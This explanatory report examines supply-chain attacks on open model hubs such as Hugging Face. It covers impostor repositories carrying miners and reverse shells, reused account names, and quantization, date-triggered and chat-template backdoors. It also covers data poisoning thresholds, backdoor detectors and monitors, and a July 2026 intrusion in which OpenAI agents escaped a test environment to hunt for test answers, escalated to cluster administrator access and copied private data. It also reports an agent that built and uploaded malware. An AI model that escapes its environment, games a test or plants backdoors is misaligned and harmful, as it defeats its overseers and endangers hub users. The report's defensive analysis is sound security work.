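Some attackers imitate models so ordinary that few people would inspect them closely. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, in a campaign that began in September 2026. The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The attackers targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards, and the attack worked if the victim had allowed custom code to run when the model loaded.

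The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, disguised it as a Linux system process and deleted any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later version could break out of its container, the isolated environment in which many servers run models, and take over the whole machine.

By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, almost 90% of the campaign's total. Hugging Face's scanners had missed it because the attack was in Python code.

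Pluto warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers, which was probably much smaller given that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

A less careful fake from March 2026 drew far fewer downloads. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), halaali198 describes a repository that also posed as a Qwen2 model and contained only a pickle file that opened a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads in three days. It was called LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, a name that nobody looking for Qwen would type. The better name of qwen2-tiny may explain some of the difference, but that repository was probably online for longer, and either count could include automated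 downloads.

On 24 November JFrog found an AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks step by step) doing this work. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog has high confidence that the agent itself built, uploaded and tested the malicious models. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it.

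The agent's first fake model, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, stole passwords and keys from any machine that loaded it unsafely and posted them to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and thereby published its own OpenAI key and database password.

Five hours later the same account posted a fake Mistral model under a new name that looked like a real person's. This one had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

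Only two of the 13 repositories were bait, while nine were tests and two were for storing stolen data. A count of "13 malicious repositories" would therefore exaggerate how often a user could have fallen for this attack. The case is more relevant to how many attacks are attempted, because an agent that can write, upload and test a fake model within hours leaves very little work for a human attacker.

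### Names that publishers leave behind

People who load a model from a reused account name may have made no mistake. They chose the model when it was genuine, and the name in their code hasn't changed since.

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, the hub made the name available again. A new owner could then recreate a deleted model under its exact old name.

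If a publisher deletes its account without transferring its models, software that requests them gets an error, so somebody may notice and fix the code. The danger is greater when the publisher first transfers its models to another account, as might happen after a company takeover. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the software keeps working. If the old account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and users see no interruption that would give them a reason to check.

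Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models. Its catalogue lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green tick in the catalogue meant Google had verified that a model could run on the service. Several models with a tick came from accounts that no longer existed.

The researchers registered one of the missing names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, though with limited reach within Google's cloud.

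They then found abandoned names in the catalogue of Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, a similar service, and the same method worked there. It gave them the permissions of the system running the model, which could give an attacker initial access to a customer's cloud account. They removed the malicious code from both models after the tests. Google's data-science site, Kaggle, also listed several models with reusable names.

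A search of GitHub turned up thousands of projects that referred to models whose account names anyone could register, including some well-known ones. Each was an opportunity for attack, but Saraf and Balassiano report no criminal who had used one. Their tests are still strong evidence about the success rate, because an attacker who gets the right name doesn't have to persuade anyone. The tests also show that a customer who never visits an open hub can receive an impostor's model through a large company's catalogue.

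After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for abandoned models and now blocks their deployment. But in September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano wrote that anyone who fetches models by name alone still faced the wider risk.

### Does open publication make impersonation cheap?

Protect AI argues that free sharing of files, combined with lookalike names, helps attackers spread malicious code. The full argument needs four premises: that publishing under a believable name takes almost no effort or money, that users judge models by things an attacker can fake, that attackers lose little when a hub removes their uploads, and that an approval process would make impersonation harder.

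Publishing fake repositories very likely takes little effort. One operator ran 31 of them from seven accounts, and an AI agent published 13 in a day.

It is much harder to say how often users fall for the disguise. The Qwen2 attacker earned some money, so at least a few people did. But most of the other evidence is download counts, which are unreliable.

Removal doesn't stop a determined attacker. After Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the first Qwen2 accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's report came out, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy from another account was still available. Removal still sets the attacker back, because each new repository has to attract users from scratch.

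The premise about approval is the weakest. An approval process would stop most throwaway accounts, but abandoned names got past the checks at Google and Microsoft. Impostors can also work outside hubs. The fake ChatGPT and Claude apps reached people through Google, and someone looking for a Qwen model could just as easily land on a fake website.

The argument therefore holds for the number of attempts, which open publication almost certainly raises. It is less convincing about whether each attempt succeeds, which depends heavily on how a hub displays names and ranks repositories. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 5stars217 (2024) makes this point from experience as a red-teamer, someone who attacks organisations with their permission to find weaknesses. 5stars217 worries less about malicious models existing, since nobody would run most of them, than about an interface that lets an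 attacker's account pass for a real company's. The fake Privacy Filter fits this view, because Hugging Face's trending list showed it to users.

### What the remedies would cost

A hub could verify publishers, retire the names of deleted accounts, or encourage users to pin their downloads, each of which addresses different kinds of deception.

| Deception | Verified publishers | Retired names | Pinning |
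|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name or copied description | Helps users who look for the mark | No effect | No effect |
| Inflated popularity | Helps if rankings favour verified accounts | No effect | No effect |
| Taken-over account | No effect, since the attacker gets the mark too | No effect | Helps until the user updates |
| Reused account name | Helps if a new owner must verify again | Prevents it | Helps, because the pinned version is missing |

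Verification means checking that an account with a company's name belongs to that company, then marking the account as verified. Publication can remain just as open, because people without the mark can still upload. But users might avoid unmarked accounts, which would hurt students, hobbyists and anyone who prefers to stay anonymous. Requiring verification to upload would end open publication.

The mark would also have a large limitation, because almost all GGUF conversions of Qwen models come from third parties, and verification would confirm only their identities.

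Signing has a similar limit, because a valid signature on one file doesn't guarantee that the rest of the package is safe. The fake ChatGPT and Claude apps included genuine programs signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, which then loaded a malicious file placed beside them.

A hub could also detect lookalike names automatically. *TypoSmart* (2025), a detection system for software registries, helped remove 3,658 lookalike packages in one month and raised 70.4% fewer false alarms than earlier work. But on a model hub, honest converters and impostors can use the same sort of repository name. The hub could flag such names for review with little loss of openness, but blocking them automatically would shut out many legitimate publishers.

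Retiring names offers the best trade-off of the three. If a hub never released the name of a deleted account, nobody could carry out the attack that Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated, and everyone could still publish under any other name. The hub would need to let genuine owners reclaim their names, and perhaps to retire only the names of accounts that had published something, so that pranksters couldn't use up good names by opening and deleting accounts. It could also show an account's former names, which would have exposed the JFrog agent's change of identity.

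Pinning software to an exact version of a repository works well against reused names, since an attacker can recreate the repository's name but not that version. It doesn't restrict what others can publish or download, but the user stops receiving updates, including security fixes, until they choose a new version.

Pinning a version can also protect users from a publisher who turns a model malicious later. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes models that contained a hidden malicious program from the start but received its trigger only in a later update. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), that update came on 26 November. Users who had pinned an earlier version had the program on their disk but not the trigger.

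Pinning doesn't protect someone who chose the impostor in the first place. Every copy of the fake Privacy Filter was malicious, and pinning one wouldn't have kept the attack from changing, because the script fetched its malware from elsewhere and the attackers could replace that malware at any time. In some related kinds of software, attacks may usually be present from the start. The security company Ox Security studied MCP servers, programs that connect AI agents to outside tools, and found that 82% of the suspect ones were malicious from the first version it saw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. No comparable figure exists for models.

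## Harmful behaviour hidden in weights, templates and training data

A model can do harm without running malicious code on anyone's computer. An attacker can train one to write insecure programs or recommend a fraudulent website, which causes damage when somebody relies on the output. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from a backdoor in its weights, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

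A file scanner can correctly find no malware in a backdoored model, because it looks for code and no single number in the weights is malicious. Ordinary testing may miss the backdoor too, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

The two kinds of attack are more alike when a model works as an agent, because the changed behaviour can then be a command that the agent runs.

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own models. It concerns how often attacks succeed in taking effect and going unnoticed, and gives little idea of how many attackers try.

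### Weights that misbehave once compressed

People who run models on their own computers mostly use compressed versions. Compression, or quantization, rounds each number in the weights to one of a small set of values so that the model fits in less memory. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once somebody compresses it into the GGUF format.

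The attack works because compression rounds a model's weights, so many slightly different models become the same compressed model, just as 2.1 and 2.4 both round to 2. The researchers trained a model to misbehave, then trained the misbehaviour out while limiting how far the weights could move, so that most would still round to the same values. The full-precision model then passed its tests, but compressing it brought the misbehaviour back. This can happen even when the person converting the model is honest and uses standard software.

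They tested three models and nine types of GGUF compression. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, when they targeted all nine types at once:

| Measure | Original model | Tampered model, full precision | Tampered model, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% |

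The paper's headline effects of 88.7, 30.1 and 85.0 percentage points are the largest gaps between the last two columns. The 88.7-point figure overstates the damage, because the tampered model wrote safer code at full precision than the original did. Compared with the original, the share of secure code fell by at most 60 points, which is still a large drop. The tampered model's perfect score at full precision could also attract more users.

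This attack is easier to detect than most backdoors because its only trigger is compression, so anyone who tests the compressed file can see the insecure code. But the third parties who usually make GGUF conversions have little reason to repeat the developer's safety tests. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before compression restored the original level of code security. The right amount differed between models, and Llama began to lose capability at ten times the amount that worked for it.

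A publisher can also train a model to misbehave in response to an ordinary trigger, such as a date. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that behaved correctly until the system date reached a chosen year, then began sending the user's credentials to an outside server. After that date, the agents did this on at least 99.6% of requests, and their replies never mentioned it. A user would not learn of the theft from the models' benchmark scores. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger of the two models, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), scored about the same as the original, and the smaller one lost about six points.

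### Hidden instructions in chat templates

A language model reads one continuous stream of text, so it needs markers to show which parts come from the user and which are standing instructions. A small program called a chat template adds these markers each time someone sends a message. GGUF model files include a chat template alongside the weights, and an attacker who edits it can add instructions to a conversation without training the model.

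In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe tested backdoored chat templates on eighteen models from seven families. They edited each template to add an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers whenever a user included an ordinary phrase asking for a precise answer. They ran every model with the original and the edited template, with and without the phrase, on 500 questions in each of the four conditions.

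Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the original template and no phrase to 14.8% with the edited template and the phrase. The phrase or the edited template alone changed accuracy by only 1.7 points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model gave medicine instead of the priesthood as the career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him.

In a second test, the template contained an instruction to include a link chosen by the attacker. Models included a visible link in 90% of triggered answers, a hidden one in 81% and an encoded one in 67%. They never included any of these links without the trigger. The researchers repeated their tests on three models in four inference engines, the programs that run models. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average. All four engines run the template before the model receives any input, so changing engines gives no protection.

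Results with agents were more mixed. In simulated banking, office and travel tasks, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time with two models but only 19% with a third. The third model often stuck to the user's request or reached its output limit while still reasoning. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed each purchase as normal.

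Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face and published the scan result for one of them, which had passed every check. An older flaw let templates run code on the user's machine, and developers fixed it by restricting what templates could do. That restriction doesn't stop Fogel and colleagues' attack, because the harmful part is plain English addressed to the model.

Templates are readable, so they are much easier to inspect than weights. A user can compare a downloaded template with the one the original developer published, but many honest publishers customise theirs, so a difference doesn't prove tampering. A hub could check templates more efficiently. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across more than 1.8 million GGUF files, few enough for a small team to read each one.

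Reviewers would have to read the template inside the file. Pillar Security (2025) had already warned that a repository's page could show a clean template while the download contained a malicious one. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models at home, responded at the time that users were responsible for vetting models. Neither had committed to a fix when the 2026 study came out.

Criminals have since used the technique on Hugging Face. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes five malicious repositories that Malspark found in November 2026. In two of them, an altered template made the model begin each reply with a command. Running the command installed the program hidden in the model file, but chatting alone did not. The other three targeted agents that could run commands themselves. 黃 reports 2,807 downloads before Hugging Face removed all five.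 Nobody has published a count of people who ran the command.

### How much poisoned data an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of model size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

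Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments), so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the number needed stays this low, the attack gets no harder as training sets grow, and attackers have more places to plant their documents.

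The result has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and not a very useful one for an attacker. The study also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Two studies from 2026 tested more harmful behaviour:

| Study | Stage poisoned | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Initial training | Gibberish | 100 | No backdoor |
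| | | | 250 | Backdoor at every model size |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Sends out credentials | Under 750 | No backdoor |
| | | | About 1,000 or more | Backdoor common |
| Hu and colleagues | Initial training | Issues an attacker's command | 2,500 | 1.4% of triggered prompts |
| | | | About 500,000 | 20.0% of triggered prompts |

Pallakonda and colleagues partly replicated the finding. In 161 fine-tuning runs (extra training on a smaller dataset), whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But the attack needed at least three times as many examples as the gibberish backdoor. Adding too many also made the attack easier to detect. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 backdoored models showed no backdoor behaviour on at least 98% of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 otherwise.

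*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows the attack through every stage of building an agent. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, or about 500,000 documents, and kept all later training clean. They counted a triggered prompt as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. The later stages hardly affected the backdoor. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of triggered prompts after the first of these stages and 92.7% after the last.

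That figure is for a trigger that occurs naturally, a company's name in a file path. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, average success was 10.5%. The table compares single training runs with the rare string, where reducing the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 lowered success from 20.0% to 1.4%. So 250 documents is not a general threshold for dangerous behaviour. These runs can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

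The effect of model size also remains unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate of the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite trend. After models were trained to follow instructions, about 40% of a planted bias remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The results may differ because a bias towards one name over another is easier to train away than a fixed command. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

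### How the harm spreads to other models

A poisoned dataset can affect every model trained on it, whoever publishes the model. The attacker may not have to upload anything. LAION-400M is a list of web addresses for about 400 million images, and the image at an address can change after the list is published. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for roughly $60. Pinning the dataset to one version wouldn't prevent this, because it only keeps the list of addresses from changing.

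Someone who fine-tunes a poisoned base model starts from the attacker's weights and may leave the backdoor in place. Testing the base model first may not reveal it. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor rarely showed after initial training and emerged only when further training taught the model to hold a conversation. Fine-tuning can itself be the trigger, according to earlier work described in *You Are the Trigger* (2026).

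Inheritance isn't certain, though. Souly and colleagues gave one backdoored model more clean training and found that the backdoor slowly weakened.

There is little evidence of deliberately poisoned datasets on hubs. A blog, theguptalog (2026), claims that its author uploaded a poisoned dataset to Hugging Face in October 2025 and recorded 2,400 downloads in six months. The claim is unverified, and the downloads wouldn't show that anyone had trained a model on the data.

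### Does having the weights help to find a backdoor?

A defender who has a model's weights can run tests that are impossible through a website. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for suspicious strings and checks whether each one acts like a trigger. A trigger tends to dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't always have to recover the exact string.

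The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It did less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as insecure code, recovering a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. On a hub with 3 million models, that scanner would raise hundreds of thousands of false alarms.

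Other methods find clues without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment". The method ranked related words such as "deploy" first, which would give an investigator a strong lead. But none of its suggestions set off the backdoor, so the investigator would still lack proof.

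*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of its base model, then measures how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary. Many tokens stand out in any fine-tuned model, so Khilar also measured several clean fine-tuned models as a baseline. For all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

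Khilar then tried to defeat the method by training a backdoored model to keep the measured signal small. This hid the trigger in all eight cases, and the backdoor still worked every time. Attackers who know what a pickle scanner checks for can evade it in the same way.

Larger models are harder to check this way. Khilar cites a related method that could perfectly separate clean from poisoned fine-tunes at 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. TrojAI, a US government research programme, likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison.

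An open hub has an advantage here because it already stores many base models and honest fine-tunes. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that hubs could retrain a clean version of a suspect model and compare how far each has moved from the base. By their measure, the poisoned models had moved 2.20 and 1.46 times as far as the clean ones. But the hub would need the suspect model's training recipe, which a dishonest publisher could misstate, and would have to do a training run for every model it checked. For a newly developed base model, there may be no clean version to compare.

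Access to the weights also lets users monitor a model's internal activity as it runs. In a 2024 experiment described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues built simple classifiers that distinguished triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, without using examples of the trigger. Such classifiers detect a backdoor only when it activates, so users have to keep them running. They may not help remove the backdoor, because *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour that follows.

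Pallakonda and colleagues built one of the most effective defences for agents, a monitor that works without access to the model's weights and checks each action before the agent carries it out. It caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But the malicious actions were all the same command in different conversations, so the monitor may do less well against other attacks.

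Inspection also has theoretical limits. Khilar describes proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. These proofs cover certain image models and simpler networks. Kaneko argues that backdoors learned from poisoned data are easier to recover, because an investigator can reconstruct any trigger that training can teach. If that is right, inspecting weights is more useful against someone who has only poisoned the training data than against a malicious publisher, who can edit the weights before uploading them.

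## The hub's own servers as a target

An attacker who breaks into a hub's servers may be able to alter a genuine model that people already use, without needing anyone to choose a malicious one. The next time those people's software fetched the model, it would get the attacker's version from the correct account and address.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and gained wide access. This is mainly evidence about how much harm one successful attack could do, since a single case can't show how often such attacks succeed.

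### Why a hub opens strangers' files

Hugging Face's servers read part of each dataset to show a preview of its rows, scan model files for malware, convert files to other formats and run the code in strangers' Spaces. Each of these services lets an attacker send input to software inside the company, whereas if the hub only stored files and passed them on unopened, a malicious upload would endanger only the people who downloaded it.

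Willison (2026) quotes the blogger Martin Alderson, who says Hugging Face has "more interfaces than I can count" that run untrusted models and code. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says dataset-processing systems get almost no security scrutiny because companies focus on the application and treat everything behind it as plumbing.

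Refusing to open uploads would protect the hub, but its users would lose the malware scans and previews. A better precaution is to open each file in a sandbox that holds no passwords and can't reach the company's network, so that an attacker who took over the sandbox would gain very little.

Hugging Face had already had problems of this kind. In April 2024, according to Techzine, researchers found a flaw, since fixed, that let attackers run code while the hub was building a hosted application, or Space. Weeks later the company disclosed that someone might have read passwords and keys that Space owners had stored with it. According to Dataconomy (2024), it pledged to strengthen the security of its "entire infrastructure".

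### How the July 2026 intrusion unfolded

The intruders were OpenAI agents that had left a test environment and were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Both companies have published detailed accounts, Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) and OpenAI in a technical report that August.

On 10 July, according to OpenAI, an agent found access tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the hub. The tokens had write access, so anyone who found them could publish through those users' accounts.

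Early the next morning, a Saturday, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited a file-disclosure fault. Three minutes later, one of Hugging Face's servers tried to read the dataset and returned its own private files, including keys to the company's live systems.

That afternoon the agents exploited a second fault, a template injection, which made the server run text from a dataset's configuration as code. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the live processes that prepare datasets for display.

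Both faults were in software that reads a dataset's configuration. Willison notes that a year earlier, Hugging Face had removed the option in its datasets library to run a publisher's own code. As with the flaws in Diffusers and Transformers, blocking the obvious route for code left a less obvious one through the configuration.

By late Saturday evening the agents had full control of one machine and a credential for a tool that manages access to the company's clusters, which are groups of machines run as one system. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's timeline, reports that a setup error had given the tool's account full administrator rights. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from first running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Some of that access was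 read-only, but the agents also started privileged programs in two other clusters, so they could change at least part of the system.

Over the next day and a half, they used stolen keys to join Hugging Face's private network and copy private code and data. Their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off their network access.

Investigators used an open-weight model to decode the agents' files and recovered about 17,600 actions. The number covers the whole attack, including 3,779 actions on 9 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers. According to noze's breakdown, 7,677 took place on the Saturday. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 failed, so the total shows how persistently the agents tried but is a poor measure of the damage they did.

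The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. An AI-assisted monitoring system detected the intrusion, but noze says that nobody connected the warnings from several security tools in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

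There may have been an earlier chance to stop the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report from September, describes evidence that the agents had taken over two user accounts by 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to the hub's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents seemed to be probing for a way in, but saw no sign that they had found one.

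### What the agents reached

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents reached | What investigators found they had not done |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' content | Five datasets that appear to hold test challenges and solutions | Affected any other customer models, datasets, Spaces or packages |
| Dataset server's database | Its contents, including records of search queries | Changed it or copied it in bulk |
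| Private source code | Four repositories, which they downloaded | Merged or released the change they proposed to a private repository |
| Published software | Permission to write to source code | Altered published packages or container images |
| Credentials | Keys to the private network, cloud services, code and staff messaging | (not applicable) |

This was therefore a breach of a supplier, not a completed supply-chain attack on its users, because nobody has found a public model or dataset that the agents altered. In terms of the five steps, the agents aimed their malicious datasets at Hugging Face's own machines and never published a malicious file for the hub's users to choose.

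The finding of no tampering rests partly on Hugging Face's check of its published software against expected fingerprints, which are short strings calculated from a file's contents that change if any part of the file does. The check is good evidence for the files it covers. Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. But Hugging Face and OpenAI both have an interest in the outcome, and noze noted in July that no independent forensic report had appeared.

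The finding also doesn't show what the agents could have done. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents had write access, even though no unauthorised package shipped. They changed a private repository on a separate branch and opened a draft proposal to add the change to the main code, which triggered an automated test. Someone closed the proposal and deleted the branch before anything was merged.

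The stolen material also spread further than the table suggests. The agents used public repositories on the hub to send instructions to the machines they controlled and to store what they took. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that outside researchers found two of these repositories and retrieved 510 of the 544 objects listed in them, including stolen files that were largely intact. Because the repositories were public, the researchers could examine part of the attack independently. Anyone else who found the repositories could also have copied the same files, although the agents had encrypted some of what they stored.

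### Open publication, exposed tokens and cloud permissions

The attack began with an upload, which was easy because an open hub accepts uploads from almost anyone. A hub that accepted datasets only from approved publishers would have turned away a newly created account, but it might not have stopped these agents. They had tokens for 14 existing users and needed only one of them to be an approved publisher.

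The exposed tokens were probably convenient but not necessary in July, since the agents might have managed to open their own account. The tokens would have been essential on a hub with restricted publication. The users who exposed them made the original mistake, but a hub can search its public files for tokens and cancel any that still work. The 14 tokens were not an isolated find, since agents had already used six other exposed tokens on 26 May, according to OpenAI's report.

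Without the two faults in dataset processing, the upload and the tokens would not have got the agents into the servers. Such faults are a risk for any service that opens other people's files, including a vetted catalogue that accepts uploads from only a few companies. An open hub is more exposed because many more people can send it files and it has to handle whatever formats they use.

Ordinary cloud security mistakes turned a few compromised workers into a company-wide breach. Hugging Face's list of weaknesses, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, includes overly broad access, long-lived credentials and an exposed service that gives machines their cloud credentials. The company says a capable human attacker could have exploited the same flaws. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that once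 the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials.

The incident provides some evidence that narrow permissions limit damage. One agent exploited the template-injection fault on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine running that worker. These let the agent read information about the machine, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets, so the fault did far less damage there than where permissions were broader.

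Bad permissions have little to do with whether a platform is open to the public. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research network, where the public can't publish anything, and read 956 secrets. The comparison with the hub is uneven because OpenAI had placed the agents inside its network. Still, the incident is reason to doubt that a closed company would have contained them much better once they were in.

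Open publication thus mainly gave attackers more ways to try to get in. The processing faults determined whether the attempt succeeded, and the permissions determined how far the attack spread.

### If the agents had wanted to alter models

These agents were looking for test answers. An intruder who wanted to harm the hub's users could have tried to alter popular models. Which checks would have revealed the change depends on where it was made.

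Someone with the 14 exposed tokens could have added malicious versions to repositories the tokens' owners controlled, without breaking into Hugging Face. Each change would appear in the repository's history under that token owner's name. People who had pinned an earlier version would be safe, and anyone who compared the versions could see that the weights had changed. The likely harm depends on how popular those repositories are, which neither company has said.

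An intruder who controlled the hub's storage might instead replace a file without creating a new version, so the history would look normal. During the July attack, the agents forged a pass that let them read files from the hub's internal storage, but neither company reports that the agents could write to it.

A downloader could detect a replaced file by calculating its fingerprint and comparing it with one recorded before the breach. Pinning protects people only if their software makes this comparison or they keep using a copy they downloaded earlier. A fingerprint shown on the hub's page is a poor reference because the intruder might control that page too. A developer's signature would also reveal the change, unless the intruder had the signing key.

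Agents carried out a substitution like this in OpenAI's own network, where they put their own file under the name of a trusted one in a software package store. Anything that requested the trusted file could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program fetched it, so this attack was also incomplete. It still shows that the method works on a real system.

Changing the hub's software would be harder to detect. An intruder who got a malicious change into the code that serves files could send altered models only to chosen customers. Everyone else would download the genuine file and find nothing wrong when they checked it. To detect the change, the targeted customers would need a fingerprint from outside the hub. The agents' unmerged proposal is weak evidence that Hugging Face's review process would have stopped such a change, since the proposal was a draft and there is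 no sign that the agents tried to get it approved.

People downloading a model for the first time would be the most exposed, because they have no earlier copy or fingerprint to compare it with. A model with 7.2 million downloads a month, like the most popular of the pickle files, averages about 10,000 an hour. According to noze's timeline, the agents held the cluster administrator's credential for roughly 39 hours before their last recorded action. That one model would be downloaded about 390,000 times in that period. Repeat downloads and pinned versions would make the number of victims much lower, but it could still be far higher than for any of the fake repositories.

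### One large target or many small ones

In the worst case, one breach of a central hub could affect everyone who depends on it, which is why critics call such hubs a single point of failure. It is less clear whether concentration also increases the average harm.

Suppose one hub has a million users and a 1% chance each year of a breach that reaches all of them, which exposes 10,000 people a year on average. If the same users are spread evenly across 100 separate sites, each with the same 1% chance, the average is still 10,000 (100 × 0.01 × 10,000). Breaches of the hub are rare but reach every user, while at least one of the small sites is breached in about 63% of years. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that concentration alone doesn't raise the average.

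Critics need a further premise to show that a hub makes things worse on average. They could argue that a hub attracts more attacks because it holds more. The July incident supports this, since Hugging Face concluded that the agents looked for test answers there because they inferred that the hub might store them. Critics could also argue that the same harm is worse when it happens all at once than when it is spread over time, because users have no safe alternative. That is plausible, although many users would still have older copies on their own machines or could use another hub.

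Defenders of hubs reply that a central operator can repair a fault and warn everyone at once. Hugging Face closed both routes into its servers, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials without its users having to install anything. If 100 sites had run the same faulty software, each operator would have had to notice and fix the problem, and some probably wouldn't have. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, the hub had already replaced two of those credentials.

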